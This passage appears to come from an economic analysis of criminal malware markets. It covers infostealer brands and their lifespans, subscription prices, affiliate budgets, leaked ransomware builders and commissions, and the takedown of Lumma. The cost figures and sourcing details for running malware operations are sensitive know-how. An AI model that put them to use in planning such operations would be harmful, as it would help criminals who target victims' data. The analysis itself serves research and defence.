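| RedLine | February 2020 | — | $150 a month or $900 for life (2023) | — | Still on sale |
| Taurus | April 2020 | $150 for life (2021) | $100 for life (2022) | Probably Predator | Late 2021; cause unknown |
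| Mars | June 2021 | $140 a month or $800 for life | $160–200 (2022) | Arkei, through Oski | April 2022; a forum banned its sellers as scammers |

Five of these products have both a launch date and an exit date. AZORult's brand lasted roughly 29 months, counting from the middle of 2016, Predator's 22, Taurus's 20, Mars's 10 and Oski's 8. The average is 18 months, but this excludes the products that survived. By the end of February 2023, Vidar had been on sale for 51 months, Raccoon for 43 (not counting its break) and RedLine for 36.

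The eight products spent a combined 219 months on the market, and five of them left. The exit hazard was 5/219, or 2.3% a month, which gives an average brand life of about 44 months if the hazard was constant. Counting Raccoon's break as an exit raises the hazard to 2.7% and shortens the average life to about three years.

Five exits are too few to estimate the average life precisely, and are compatible with anything from about 19 months to 11 years. The sample also favours survivors, because analysts mostly write about products that succeed. Proofpoint's *Thief in the night* describes Nocturnal Stealer, which went on sale for about $25 in March 2018. The 2022 surveys by KELA, DarkOwl and Cyberint don't mention it, so it may well have disappeared without anyone recording when. Including such products would shorten the average, perhaps by a lot.

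The people behind these brands probably lasted longer than the brands. According to the security company Infoblox, when Predator's developers promoted Taurus in April 2020, they said Predator was closed. They denied any part in Taurus, but Outpost24's *An In-Depth analysis of the new Taurus Stealer* concludes that the same developer seems to have written both. In May 2022 DarkOwl saw a forum member selling the source code of the two products together, "straight from the author's hands". Oski's sellers vanished in July 2020, and the product returned the following year as Mars, according to the security company WatchGuard. If the same people ran both products in each pair, only three operators left the market in those 219 months, and operators lasted about six years on average.

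The infostealers that entered the market in 2022 were too new for their lifetimes to be measured. The next table lists eight of them for which Cyberint or KELA recorded a price.

| Entrant | First seen in 2022 | Price | Code ancestry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ginzo | March | Free | — |
| META | March | $125 a month or $1,000 for life | RedLine, according to its seller |
| Eternity | March | $300 for life | Possibly another stealer, Jester; its promoters deny this |
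| Spectre5.0 | April | $300 a month | New, according to its seller |
| Rhadamanthys | August | $250 a month | — |
| Aurora | November | $125 a month or $1,000 for life | — |
| Mint | — | $30 a month | — |
| Titan | — | $100 a month | — |

Cyberint recorded no exits among these eight by February 2023, so their full lifespans were still unknown. If 20 products had entered the market evenly through 2022, their average age at the end of February 2023 would have been eight months. At an exit hazard of 2.3% a month, about three would already have left. This is a rough baseline for later years, when many more early exits would suggest that products had become shorter-lived.

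### Cheap code before AI

Many sellers didn't have to write a stealer from scratch. Vidar was not the only product built on Arkei's code: SANS Internet Storm Center's *Arkei Variants* traces Oski and Mars to the same family from the traffic that infected computers send. The malware-analysis service ANY.RUN first saw Arkei in May 2018, and Vidar was on sale six months later. Arkei's code was thus still earning money through Vidar after 57 months, whatever had become of the original brand. (Vidar has lasted well beyond the period covered here: Malpedia's *Vidar* page lists new reports on it as late as October 2026.)

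In September 2018, Fokin, Gubi and Lechtik (2018) reported in *The ‘Gazorp’ Dark Web Azorult Builder* that a website was producing free working copies of the infostealer AZORult, with a control panel. Builders for two paid versions had also leaked. AZORult's seller released version 3.3 at the start of October, and Gubi (2018), in *The Emergence of the New Azorult 3.3*, suggests that the seller wanted to offer something worth paying for again.

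It didn't work for long, and before the end of the year the seller closed sales for good, announcing that "all software has a shelf life". Kaspersky's *AZORult++* reports that some people blamed the free copies. After the Zeus code leaked, Citadel's developers charged thousands of dollars for an improved version, even though the original was free. AZORult cost only $100, which left its seller much less money for improvements.

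AZORult remained in use after its seller left. KELA's *What's Dead May Never Die* (2020) connects it with more than 300,000 infections on sale at Genesis Market. In February 2020, Google changed how Chrome protects saved passwords, and AZORult could no longer read them. Forum members said that older cracked copies of other stealers couldn't either. Raccoon's developers updated their product that month, and users reported that KPOT's developers had too. Within about a week, a different trojan had replaced AZORult as the main source of new infections on Genesis.

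The free copies had lasted about 17 months from the 2018 leaks, so free code could compete with paid products for that long. But its users needed someone to update it when Google changed Chrome, and nobody had a financial reason to take on that upkeep cost for people who weren't paying. Taking over development was also harder than copying the code. Some of the seller's followers had started rewriting AZORult in another programming language in 2019, and Kaspersky found that their version lacked several features and mishandled its own settings.

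Free copies of the leading products were also easy to find in 2022. Secureworks lists cracked versions of RedLine and Vidar as widely available and cracked versions of Raccoon as limited. One forum member told others that a cracked RedLine also sent its logs to somebody else. DarkOwl found cracked copies of Mars and of BlackGuard, another rented stealer, and saw people warning each other about backdoors in them.

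A would-be seller could buy source code outright. In May 2022, DarkOwl saw an offer that included three versions of Predator and four of Taurus, without support, for $4,000. Taurus's code had leaked in December 2021, so part of this package was already free elsewhere. The code stayed in circulation for years after the Taurus brand ended. In March 2024, russianpanda95 (2024) examined GlorySprout, a stealer that an informant had identified as a Taurus clone.

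We can use that $4,000 to estimate code's share of a copier's costs. Le Bourhis, Tibirna and Bourgue (2023) found in *Infostealers* that sellers generally worked in teams of up to three. Suppose a team of three costs $5,400 a month, at $1,800 each, the average in Conti's development budget. With a monthly exit hazard of 2.3% and a monthly discount rate of 5%, buying source code for $4,000 adds about $290 a month to fixed costs, or 5% of the total. In the Salop model, cutting the cost of the code by 90% would increase the number of sellers by only about 2%.

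An original product costs more to build. Raccoon's team announced its break on 25 March 2022 and officially released the rewritten version on 30 June. If three people did the work in those three months, it cost about $16,000 at Conti's rates, though they may have started earlier. A single developer who spent a year on a stealer, about as long as Pandemiya took, would cost $21,600. At that price the build share is about 23%, and cutting the build cost by 90% would increase the number of sellers by 12%. Conti's wages are a doubtful guide to what independent sellers expect to earn, and I have left out hosting and advertising, which would lower both shares. Still, AI that only writes first versions should help original developers far more than copiers, who had already avoided most of the cost.

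### Whether copying lowered prices

Cheap copies did not push down the leading sellers' prices. Early in the period, most buyers seem to have paid only once. Kaspersky called AZORult's $100 price relatively high. According to ANY.RUN's *What is Predator the Thief?*, Predator started at about $30, and it later cost $150. The news site TechNadu put Oski at $70 to $100. By 2022, the sellers of most of the leading products charged by the month. Six months' use would have cost $150 with a Taurus licence in 2021, plus any charges for updates, but $900 with RedLine's monthly plan or $800 with its lifetime version.

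Part of this increase could reflect a better service, since the fee for Raccoon or Vidar included a server run by the developers. That doesn't explain RedLine's price, because RedLine's customers, like Taurus's, ran their own servers. A likelier reason is that a single payment doesn't cover recurring costs. Check Point Research's *Predator the Thief* (2020) reports that Predator's seller had promised lifetime support and then cut it to six months. In the same announcement, the seller told customers to buy a good crypter elsewhere or risk losing their licence, which moved more of the cost of evasion onto them.

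Newcomers generally charged less than established sellers. Five established products cost $140 (Mars), $150 (RedLine), $200 (Raccoon and BlackGuard) and $300 (Vidar) a month, with a median of $200. The median for the six 2022 entrants with a monthly fee was $125, although two of them cost $250 or more. META's seller advertised the same code and panel as RedLine with a few improvements, including a new colour scheme, and charged $25 a month less. However, META's lifetime version cost $200 more than RedLine's.

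Established sellers barely changed their prices. RedLine still cost $150 a month in March 2023, and its lifetime price had risen from $800 to $900. Raccoon returned from its break at its old price. In the Salop model, doubling the number of sellers halves the markup, so with a marginal cost of $50, a $150 subscription should have dropped to $100. The new products had been on sale for a year at most, which may be too short for prices to adjust. But the pattern also fits the earlier argument about trust, in which unproven sellers have to charge less while proven ones keep their prices. New sellers also often start with discounts, so the number of entrants may not have caused the price gap between them and established sellers.

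Advertised prices may also hide some competition. DarkOwl found four months of Raccoon offered for $499, or about $125 a month, and RedLine for $100 a month on a darknet market.

Most entrants appear to have won few customers, judging by the logs. Cyberint gives RedLine 56% of the market in 2022, Raccoon 15%, META 11% and Vidar 10%, which leaves 8% for everyone else. At the end of February 2023, Secureworks counted 5.35 million logs on the largest log market. Raccoon accounted for 40% of them, Vidar for 34% and RedLine for 26%. The only newcomer there, RisePro, had 3,833 logs, less than 0.1%.

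These sources disagree about individual products. META's 11% is hard to reconcile with KELA's July 2022 count on a smaller market, where about 1,200 of 575,000 infected machines (0.2%) had META. Logs on sale are also a poor measure of current use, because old ones pile up and popular ones sell out. On one market, RedLine had the smallest of the three large stocks of logs, yet Secureworks describes its logs as the best sellers there.

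Sutton's quality race predicts this high concentration despite cheap code. But the owner of a log market also decides which products' logs to accept, and a new stealer is worth less to an affiliate who can't easily sell the logs it collects. That would keep newcomers small even if their software were just as good.

### Where Raccoon's customers went

Raccoon's break lets us see what happened when a leading seller suddenly left. The war in Ukraine may not be the only reason for the break, since Cyberint notes that US prosecutors later indicted one of the operators.

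Some customers said they would wait, while others asked for alternatives. Mars was an obvious candidate. Forum members were already comparing it with Raccoon and liked its low price and easy setup, according to Cyberint. Mars's developers claimed that many Raccoon users had switched before the break. iZOOlogic's *Hackers spread Mars Stealer via spoofed OpenOffice downloaders* (2022) reports that the influx overwhelmed the developers.

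By early April, buyers were complaining that nobody at Mars answered. On 16 April one of them opened a dispute over a purchase that never arrived. The next day the forum's administrator declared Mars a scam and banned its sellers, 23 days after it had seemed the likely successor. In late April KELA also saw complaints that Vidar's support team wasn't responding, and RedLine's customers reported delays.

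This resembles what happened to the small booters that couldn't cope with the customers of a rival that had closed. Mars had working software and plenty of demand, but seems to have failed at customer service. The war may also explain what happened, as some forum members suggested at the time. Either way, Mars's developers were short of people to do the work, and more code would not have helped them much.

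It is unclear whether any new products appeared in response to Raccoon's shutdown. Cyberint says META took advantage of it, but KELA dates META's first advertisement to 7 March, 18 days before the shutdown was announced. Eternity went on sale one day after the announcement, so its developers must have built it earlier. Both may still have gained customers from Raccoon's absence.

No one counted how many customers moved to each product. Eight months after its return, Raccoon had more logs on the largest market than any other stealer, so it evidently kept or regained many customers despite its three-month absence. Some of those logs may have come from the first version, however.

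### What a log sells for

Nurmi and colleagues provide the best price data for the goods that affiliates produce. They drew 1.8 million victim records from 245 collections dating from 2019 and 2020, which they found through links from RaidForums, a forum the FBI seized in 2022. The collections covered 14 malware networks, including AZORult, Arkei, Vidar, Predator, KPOT, Oski, Raccoon, Taurus and RedLine.

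All of this was free to download, so sellers of fresh logs were competing with a large supply of free old ones. Nurmi and colleagues suggest that criminals might give logs away as samples or to hide their own tracks among other people's attacks, or that a rival might leak them.

The Genesis Market listings, with their median asking price of $5, date from April 2019 to May 2022. Some 91% of them cost between $1 and $20, though a few reached $350. The number of compromised services on the machine explained part of the difference:

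price = $6.26 + $0.05 × services

The victim's country made no difference to the price. The formula gives an average price of about $8.70 at the average of 48 services per machine. This is well above the median because a few machines were expensive. The average matters more to an affiliate who sells many logs, while someone who sells a handful will probably get closer to $5 per log.

Asking prices can overstate income, but one estimate of actual sales implies a similar price. Campobasso and Allodi, cited by Nurmi and colleagues, estimated that a Russian market for stolen user profiles had sales of up to 700 profiles and $4,000 a day, or about $5.70 per profile.

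Nurmi and colleagues give 2022 subscription prices of $75 a week or $125 to $200 a month, though elsewhere in the paper the weekly range extends to $200. At $75 a week, a month costs about $325, so the weekly rate mainly suits people who are trying out a product or can't afford a whole month.

### The affiliate's budget

An affiliate has to sell 40 logs at $5 each to pay for a $200 subscription, or 23 at the average price of $8.70. If the market's owner took a hypothetical 20% commission, the number at $5 would rise to 50. If half the logs also never sold, the affiliate would have to infect 100 computers. Any cryptocurrency stolen before the sale would reduce these numbers.

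This makes the tool look cheap compared with what it brings in and suggests a lower price would attract few extra buyers. But that inference depends on affiliates' other expenses. Nurmi and colleagues list 2011 prices of $100 to $500 for sending a million spam emails and $25 to $50 for a million addresses. In Jeannot and colleagues' study, customers running campaigns also budgeted $500 to $3,000 a month for crypters. The table combines these prices into four possible monthly budgets.

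| Affiliate | Subscription | Crypter | Spreading | Total | Subscription's share | Sales needed at $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays only for the tool | $200 | $0 | $0 | $200 | 100% | 40 |
| Sends a million emails at the lowest prices | $200 | $0 | $125 | $325 | 62% | 65 |
| The same, with a cheap crypter | $200 | $500 | $125 | $825 | 24% | 165 |
| Sends a million emails at the highest prices | $200 | $3,000 | $550 | $3,750 | 5% | 750 |

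The subscription is a small cost only for the better-equipped affiliates. Halving it would cut total costs by less than 3% for the affiliate in the last row, but by 31% for the one in the second row. If every 1% fall in total costs attracted 2% more affiliates, halving the subscription would attract about 5% more affiliates like the one in the last row and 24% more like the one with a cheap crypter. The subscription's real share of costs is probably lower than in the table, since affiliates also pay for other things, such as the proxies, hosting and phone services covered in a later study by Recorded Future (2025).

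Many beginners weren't paying for a tool, although on these figures a cheaper one should matter most to them. They could use the cracked copies or join a team of traffers, whose administrators supplied the stealer, the crypter and instructions. Le Bourhis and colleagues examined more than 100 recruitment advertisements for such teams. Some teams charged a fee and let members keep all their logs, while others took a percentage.

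One team that KELA followed began advertising on 1 April 2022 and included RedLine in its offer. Two weeks later a forum banned the team, and its owner offered to sell the operation for $300, including a server, a copy of RedLine and more than 200 members. The offer may have been a scam, since a lifetime RedLine licence alone cost $800. But if 200 members shared one $150 monthly subscription, each member's share was 75 cents a month.

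This changes what the number of affiliates (L) means in the Salop model. Sellers compete for subscribers, who may be far fewer than the people spreading malware. A lower price could persuade some traffers to leave their team and subscribe for themselves, which would give sellers more customers without increasing the number of criminals.

Price mattered more when people chose between products. Forum members ridiculed BlackGuard's $700 lifetime fee, and Mars's low price was one of its attractions. A seller who used AI to develop a stealer cheaply could therefore take customers from rivals by charging less, even if few new affiliates joined the trade. Cheaper evasion could do much more to increase the number of affiliates, because halving the $3,000 crypter fee in the last row of the table would cut that affiliate's costs by 40%.

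## Leaked ransomware builders since 2021

Infostealer sellers advertise a monthly fee, but ransomware developers rarely charge one. In the typical ransomware-as-a-service operation that Gray and colleagues describe, the operators write the ransomware, recruit affiliates, process payments and run a leak site, where they name victims and threaten to publish their files. The affiliates break into networks and usually negotiate the ransoms. They pay the operators a commission on each ransom, so a lower commission leaves the affiliates with a larger share.

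An affiliate can therefore start with very little money. Check Point's *The State of Ransomware in Q3 2025* mentions a deposit of only $500 for joining LockBit, a long-running programme. Because affiliates pay commission only when they succeed, a lower commission should mostly move experienced affiliates between programmes and bring in few beginners.

Between September 2021 and September 2022, code from three ransomware groups became free, much as the Zeus code had in 2011.

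### Three leaks

Babuk's source code was the first to leak. One of the group's operators released it in September 2021, when the group had been publicly known for less than a year, according to SecurityWeek's *Leaked Babuk Code Fuels New Wave of VMware ESXi Ransomware*. The code covered Windows, network storage devices and ESXi, software that runs many virtual servers on one machine. Security researchers also had access to the code, and about two months later they released a free tool for recovering files that Babuk had encrypted.

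Conti's code leaked next, in early 2022, after the group backed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. TechRadar's *Conti ransomware source code leaked by Ukrainian researcher* reports that the person who had published the group's chats also released its administration panel, encryption program and builder. A newer version of the code came out that March, as Paganini (2022) reported in *Hacker leaked a new version of Conti ransomware source code on Twitter*.

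LockBit's builder leaked in September 2022 without the source code. Trend Micro's *LockBit Attempts to Stay Afloat With a New Version* attributes the leak to a developer associated with the group. Anyone with the builder could make a customised copy of what was then LockBit's newest ransomware, but improving the ransomware was much harder without the source code.

Like the Zeus leak, these leaks made the code almost free but did not supply the other things a ransomware group needs, such as trust. Victims as well as affiliates have to trust the group, because victims pay in the hope of getting their data back. According to Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026), large groups invest in working decryption tools for this reason. A small group called Obscura used ransomware with a bug that made files over 1 GB unrecoverable even if the victim paid.

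### What people built from the code

SentinelOne's *Hypervisor Ransomware* compares ESXi ransomware with the Babuk source code and identifies ten related families. These families appeared in the second half of 2022 and the first half of 2023, so most of their developers took about a year to use the leaked code.

At least four of the ten came from groups that already existed. Play used the code for its first known Linux version. Ransom House, which had claimed only to steal data, used it to start encrypting files. Conti's leaked chats show that the group had trouble with its own ESXi program in early 2021, and a Conti version of the Babuk code emerged in April 2022, seven months after the leak. The fourth group was REvil, though SentinelOne considers that link tentative. It suggests that Babuk, Conti and REvil may all have hired the same developer, in which case some of the similarities in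 their code did not come from the leak.

These groups used free code to add a product. Even LockBit, the market leader at the time, borrowed from its rival Conti. Malpedia lists a February 2023 report on a version called LockBit Green under Conti's name.

The newcomers seem to have been less capable. SentinelOne found that groups with fewer resources changed the Babuk code less. Cyble's *New Ransomware Strains Emerging from Leaked Conti’s Source Code* (2022) lists Putin Team, ScareCrow, BlueSky and Meow as families built on Conti's code. Putin Team published victims' details on Telegram, and Cybersecurity Help's *New ransomware strains emerge from leaked Conti’s source code* reports that ScareCrow's ransom note gave three Telegram handles. Both used the free messaging app for jobs that a large operation does with its own leak site and payment portal. RA Group, which appeared in April 2023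 using Babuk's code, had four known victims when the security company Cisco Talos described it.

The LockBit builder took even less skill to use. Securelist's *Lockbit leak, research opportunities on tools leaked from TAs* analyses 396 samples of the ransomware, of which 312 came from the leaked builders, according to Security Affairs' *Leaked LockBit 3.0 ransomware builder used by multiple threat actors*. Many had the default settings, which the analysts attributed to haste or laziness. In 77 samples, or 19%, the ransom note didn't mention LockBit, so someone else had probably made them. Some of these notes used new names, such as National Hazard Agency. The 77 samples aren't a count of new groups, because one person can make dozens of samples and an impostor may prefer to use LockBit's famous name.

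None of this shows how long the new families lasted, because SentinelOne records only when they appeared. The leaked code can stay in use for years, and Kaspersky found attackers still actively using the 2022 LockBit builder years later. Names can also return after a group closes. The original Babuk group shut down in 2021, but Allender and Sirokova (2025) came across a new channel calling itself Babuk Locker in early 2025.

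### More groups, but two strong leaders

The security company WithSecure counted 29 new ransomware groups in the first three quarters of 2023. They made up about half of the groups operating that year, according to Cyware's *Half of Ransomware Groups Operating in 2023 Are New* (2023). ITPro's *29 new ransomware groups have emerged in 2023 as attacks intensify* reports that the new groups accounted for about 25% of data leaks, or less than 1% each on average, while LockBit accounted for 21%.

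The table continues with Check Point's counts of victims on leak sites. These come from Check Point's own reports, including *The State of Ransomware Q3 2025*, and from *Ransomware victim numbers flat as active groups hit record* (Lagonsin, 2026) and *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026).

| Quarter | Victims listed | Active groups | New names | Share of the ten largest | Concentration index |
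|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | 977 | 51 | — | 68% | — |
| Q3 2025 | 1,592 | 85 | — | 57% | About 465 |
| Q1 2026 | 2,122 | 71 | 21 | 71% | About 640 |
| Q2 2026 | 2,139 | 93 | — | 58% | — |
| Q3 2026 | 2,830 | 117 | 42 | 49% | About 410 |

The last column is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all the groups' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal groups score 1,000. Check Point's published figures cover only some of the leading groups, so the calculation divides the remaining victims equally, first within the top ten and then among everyone else, which makes the results somewhat too low. LockBit's 21% share in 2023 would have contributed 441 by itself, roughly as much as all 117 groups together in the third quarter of 2026.

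Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized groups that would produce the same concentration. That number rose only from about 22 to 24 between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, although the number of active groups rose by 32. Most of the additional groups were therefore too small to affect concentration much.

The leaders gained share too. Check Point's *The Ransomware Security Report* attributed 228 and 123 victims to the two largest groups in the third quarter of 2025, together 22% of the total. A year later, *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (Davison, 2026) reported 366 for Qilin and 339 for The Gentlemen, together 25%. The next eight groups lost share to both the leaders and the newcomers. This pattern resembles Sutton's quality race at the top of the market, with something closer to free entry below.

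Leak sites are an imperfect source because they mainly show victims who haven't paid, and groups can invent or recycle entries. In July 2026, a group called DeadLock posted most of its victims in a single batch, apparently of old cases. Counting methods also differ. The research company Comparitech found 2,627 attacks in the third quarter of 2026 (Coker, 2026, *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*), 7% fewer than Check Point counted. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) covers incidents in which the company helped the victim. The Gentlemen had the largest share of these cases, at only 6%.

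Check Point's figures also allow a rough estimate of how long groups last. Of the 117 groups active in the third quarter of 2026, 51 had posted nothing in the second, so 66 were active in both. The second quarter had 91 active groups in the later count (93 in the earlier one), so 25 of them, or 27%, stopped posting. At that rate, about 10% of groups exit each month, and a brand lasts ten months on average. But nine of the 51 were older names returning after a pause. If nine of the 25 also return, about 6% exit each month, and the average life is 16 months.

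The infostealers launched before 2022 had a hazard of 2.3%, but that sample favoured successful products, while Check Point counts any group with at least one victim. Without a similar figure from before the leaks, nobody can tell whether ransomware brands have become shorter-lived. Some don't last, such as a group called Orova, which appeared in July 2026 and listed 35 victims in August and two in September.

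### Commissions and total payments

In payments made before Conti's code leaked, the developers' most common commission was 35% for Ryuk and 20% for Conti. After the Babuk leak, LockBit offered affiliates up to 80%, according to Securelist, so its developers still took at least 20%. Later commissions were lower. In 2025 Qilin offered affiliates up to 85%, leaving its developers at least 15%, and in 2026 leaked material from The Gentlemen showed affiliates getting 90% and developers 10%.

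Prices at leading programmes thus fell by about half, but only years after the code became free. The comparison isn't exact, because the figures for LockBit and Qilin are the best terms on offer, and Conti's commission varied widely.

Cutting the developer's commission from 20% to 10% raises an affiliate's income from the same ransom by 12.5% and halves the developer's. Over the same period, victims were becoming less willing to pay. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* cites a Chainalysis estimate of about $820 million in traced payments for 2025, while claimed attacks rose by 50%. MEXC's *On-chain Ransomware Payments Declined to $820 Million in 2025* puts the 2024 total at $892 million and the 2023 peak at $1.23 billion.

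Payments per claimed attack therefore fell by 39% in 2025. Chainalysis expects its total to reach $900 million as it traces more payments, which may reduce the fall to about 33%. It raised its first estimate for 2024 by almost 10%. An affiliate who moved from an 80% share to a 90% share in 2025 would still have earned 24% to 31% less per attack.

Developers had even less to share. If every payment in 2023 had carried a 20% commission, developers would have collected $246 million, or about $4.2 million for each of roughly 58 groups. At a 15% commission in 2025, they would have collected $123 million, or $1.4 million for each of 85 groups. Both estimates are too high, since groups without affiliates collect no commissions. By these estimates, the average group's income fell by about two-thirds while the number of groups grew. In the Salop model, more sellers can survive on less money only if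 fixed costs have fallen. But many of the new groups may be losing money and about to leave.

Some developers sell ransomware for a single payment instead. Sophos' *Junk gun ransomware* found 19 cheap varieties on four forums between June 2023 and February 2024. The 14 with a price cost from $20 to about $13,000, with a median of $375 according to FutureCIO's *Sophos finds junk gun ransomware infiltrates the dark web*. The developer of Kryptina, the $20 product, struggled to sell it and eventually gave it away. Meanwhile, affiliates were paying the leading programmes a tenth or more of each ransom, evidently for something other than the encryption program.

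### Leaks or police action

Cisco Talos makes the strongest claim about the leaks' effect. It argues that free code and builders let unsophisticated actors produce their own ransomware. In a conference abstract published by AAVAR, an association of antivirus researchers, it calls the leaks an important reason for the growing number of groups. Many new groups appeared in 2023, within about two years of all three leaks, which fits this explanation. The code comparisons also show that some groups used the leaked material.

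The explanation works less well after 2023. In early 2024 there were still only 51 active groups, and the ten largest had 68% of victims. Their share then fell to 57%, rose to 71% and fell again to 49%. The leaked code was free the whole time, so it can't account for these swings by itself.

Police action fits the first part of this period better. Until early 2024, LockBit accounted for 20% to 30% of victims listed on leak sites. That February, an international police operation, Cronos, seized its servers and data. ALPHV, another leading group, closed in March, about three months after an FBI operation against it, and an affiliate accused its operators of keeping an entire $22 million ransom. Affiliates of both programmes needed new groups to work with, and over the next year and a half the number of active groups rose from 51 to 85.

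Check Point Research describes a recurring pattern in which police break up a large group, its affiliates scatter, and the surviving groups absorb them. This absorption would explain why the market became more concentrated again in early 2026. According to Google Cloud, Qilin and Akira filled the gap left by LockBit, ALPHV and two other groups. LockBit's recovery failed. It listed 163 victims in the first quarter of 2026 but had dropped out of the top ten by the third, and researchers suggest that its former affiliates had settled in other groups.

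Competition for these affiliates could also explain the lower commissions. After ALPHV, affiliates had good reason to fear that developers would keep the money, so a newer programme might have to offer 90% to make up for that risk. The Gentlemen's founder had left Qilin over an unpaid commission of about $48,000.

But a takedown should increase the number of groups only until the survivors have absorbed the affiliates. Takedowns don't easily explain the 42 new names in the third quarter of 2026. According to Lagonsin, police had mostly targeted laundering services and other suppliers in the previous quarter and left individual ransomware brands alone. Lagonsin links the earlier drop in concentration (from 71% to 58%) to the end of a large campaign by the group Cl0p. That can explain only part of the drop, because without Cl0p's 127 victims, the other nine leading groups would still have had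 69% of the first-quarter total.

Other costs were falling at the same time. Access to a victim's network cost an average of $439 in early 2026, down from $1,427 three years earlier, according to Invezz's *Ransomware attacks soar as hackers pivot to small businesses* (2026). AI coding tools also became available to ransomware developers.

Some groups no longer need ransomware. They steal files and demand money to keep them private, so they spend nothing on building ransomware and have no use for a leaked encryption program. Unit 42's *Out of the Crypt* reports that attackers encrypted files in 78% of the extortion cases it handled in 2025, down from around 90% or more. Coveware says leaked chats from one such gang, Silent Ransom Group, show that it had largely given up network-wide encryption.

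The leaks and the police operations probably reinforced each other. An affiliate who lost a programme in 2024 could start a new one more easily because the code was free. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to know what share of the groups formed since 2024 use code from Babuk, Conti or LockBit. A high share among groups run by beginners would support Talos's explanation, while a high share among those run by former LockBit affiliates would suggest the code mainly helped people who were already ransomware criminals.

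### Experienced people under new names

Most of the new groups whose founders are known were run by people who had worked in ransomware before. The founder of The Gentlemen had been an affiliate of Embargo, LockBit, Medusa and Qilin, and the operator of Devman had worked with Conti and Black Basta. BetaNews' *New ransomware groups account for a quarter of all leaks* reports that in 2023 a WithSecure analyst thought Akira and several similar groups were probably former Conti affiliates.

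Similar code is weak evidence of who runs a group. WithSecure observes that ransomware staff change jobs like other IT workers and take their knowledge with them, so two groups might resemble each other because of a leak or a former employee. Payments offer another way to check. *Showing the Receipts* (2024) traced $900 million in ransoms through the negotiators who pay on victims' behalf, and found overlap and rebranding among groups.

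Starting with experience seems to make a large difference. The Gentlemen began in September 2025 with access to about 14,700 compromised network devices and listed 38 victims within weeks. Most of the 21 names that first appeared in early 2026 had fewer than ten victims in the whole quarter. Outsiders know least about the operators of these small groups, so the share of real newcomers could be much higher among them. At least one operator was probably too young to have had a long career. When Spanish and German police dismantled KillSec in 2026, they arrested a 16-year-old suspected of running it.

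Counts of group names also miss attackers who don't use one. Coveware calls them lone wolves, and they accounted for 6% of its cases in the third quarter of 2026, the same share as the ransomware group The Gentlemen.

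## Lumma, its takedown and its successors, 2022 to 2026

Lumma went on sale in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release, and by 2024 it was the most widespread infostealer. Its developer, who is based in Russia and goes by Shamel, probably didn't write it from scratch. Rapid7's *Inside Russian Market* (2025) tentatively traces Lumma to Mars and Arkei, which belong to the same family as Vidar. AI therefore had little to do with Lumma's arrival. If AI changed this market, the effect should appear in later rivals and their prices.

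### How large Lumma became

Shamel sold three subscription tiers, at $250, $500 and $1,000 a month, and offered the source code for $20,000. Microsoft's *Disrupting Lumma Stealer* quotes a November 2023 interview in which Shamel, who had reason to exaggerate, claimed about 400 active clients. Even at the lowest price, that many clients would have brought in $100,000 a month, 18 times what a team of three would have earned at Conti's wages.

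Much of the growth came later. The security company ESET detected Lumma 369% more often between June and November 2024 than in the previous half-year, according to Channel Post MEA's *ESET Reports Deepfakes Flooding Social Media and Formbook Now No.1 Infostealer*. Mid-East.Info's *ESET Threat Report* gives a further rise of 21% in early 2025, before the police intervened. Together, these make a nearly sixfold increase in about a year.

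Estimates of Lumma's market share vary widely. By late 2024 it accounted for about 92% of the logs listed on one large log market, according to Recorded Future's *Behind the Curtain*. The company's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) puts Lumma at just over 35% of the infostealer control servers detected in 2025, including the seven months after the police action. Server counts are also a poor measure of customer numbers, because Lumma's operators ran one network for all their customers, while some rivals left each affiliate to run its own server.

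The 92% covers only a small part of the trade. Microsoft found more than 394,000 computers infected with Lumma in the two months to mid-May 2025, or about 197,000 a month. In the first half of that year, the log market listed about 30,000 logs a month from all infostealers combined. At most about 15% of Lumma's victims could have appeared there, so most of the stolen data was sold elsewhere, used by the affiliates themselves or never sold.

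### What subscribers paid for

Infostealers cheaper than Lumma were easy to find. New ones in 2022 typically cost $125 a month, and SecurityWeek puts the cheapest recent subscriptions at $60. But Lumma's basic plan cost less than Vidar and StealC, which were both $300.

Managed hosting was probably a large part of Lumma's attraction. ESET explains that StealC's affiliates have to set up the control panel on their own servers, which takes some technical skill. Lumma's operators managed the whole network that received the stolen data and had to keep replacing its addresses as defenders blocked them. National Law Review's *ESET takes part in global operation to disrupt Lumma Stealer* reports 3,353 domains between June 2024 and May 2025, or about 74 new ones a week.

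If each domain cost $10, an invented figure, this would come to about $3,200 a month, or $8 for each of 400 clients. A rival with 20 clients and the same number of domains would need to charge each client $160 to cover the cost. A smaller seller would attract less attention and could manage with fewer domains, but the example shows how upkeep can favour a large seller even when everyone can get the code.

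Lumma's operators also wrote manuals for their affiliates and, from early 2024, worked with another criminal service so that affiliates could route their own traffic through infected computers. They had a bird logo and a slogan. This looks like the spending on quality and reputation that Sutton's theory predicts, and Lumma overtook cheaper products while doing it.

StealC fits the theory less well. Its developers published 37 releases in about three years, but it never came close to Lumma's share of the log market. Regular improvement may be necessary to stay in business but not enough to lead the market. The effects of spending on quality are also hard to distinguish from those of economies of scale, since both would favour the largest seller.

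The $20,000 source code plan cost as much as 80 months of the basic subscription. In the crypter study, one vendor's code cost a little over three months' rental of the service, and in 2022 somebody offered the code of Predator and Taurus together for $4,000. Lumma's code may have been worth more, but Shamel also had to consider that any buyer could become a competitor. Nobody outside the business knows whether it ever sold at that price.

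### Takedowns and what followed

Between October 2024 and November 2026, police and technology companies acted against most of the leading infostealers. The table summarises the main events.

| Date | Target | Action | What happened next | Who seems to have gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | RedLine and META | Police seized servers | RedLine carried on but left the top ten by servers in 2025 | Lumma, which was already growing |
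| May 2025 | Lumma | About 2,300 domains and the central command system seized or blocked | Servers back within days; detections down 86% in the second half of 2025 | Acreed, Rhadamanthys and Vidar |
| August to October 2025 | Lumma's alleged staff | Their identities appeared online | No separate measurement | Probably Vidar |
| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys | More than 1,000 servers taken down, including those of two other services | Sharp fall in servers by the end of the year | Vidar |
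| June 2026 | StealC and the loader Amadey | 326 servers and 142 domains, including those of other malware | Police dismantled 102 more StealC servers in November | Unknown |

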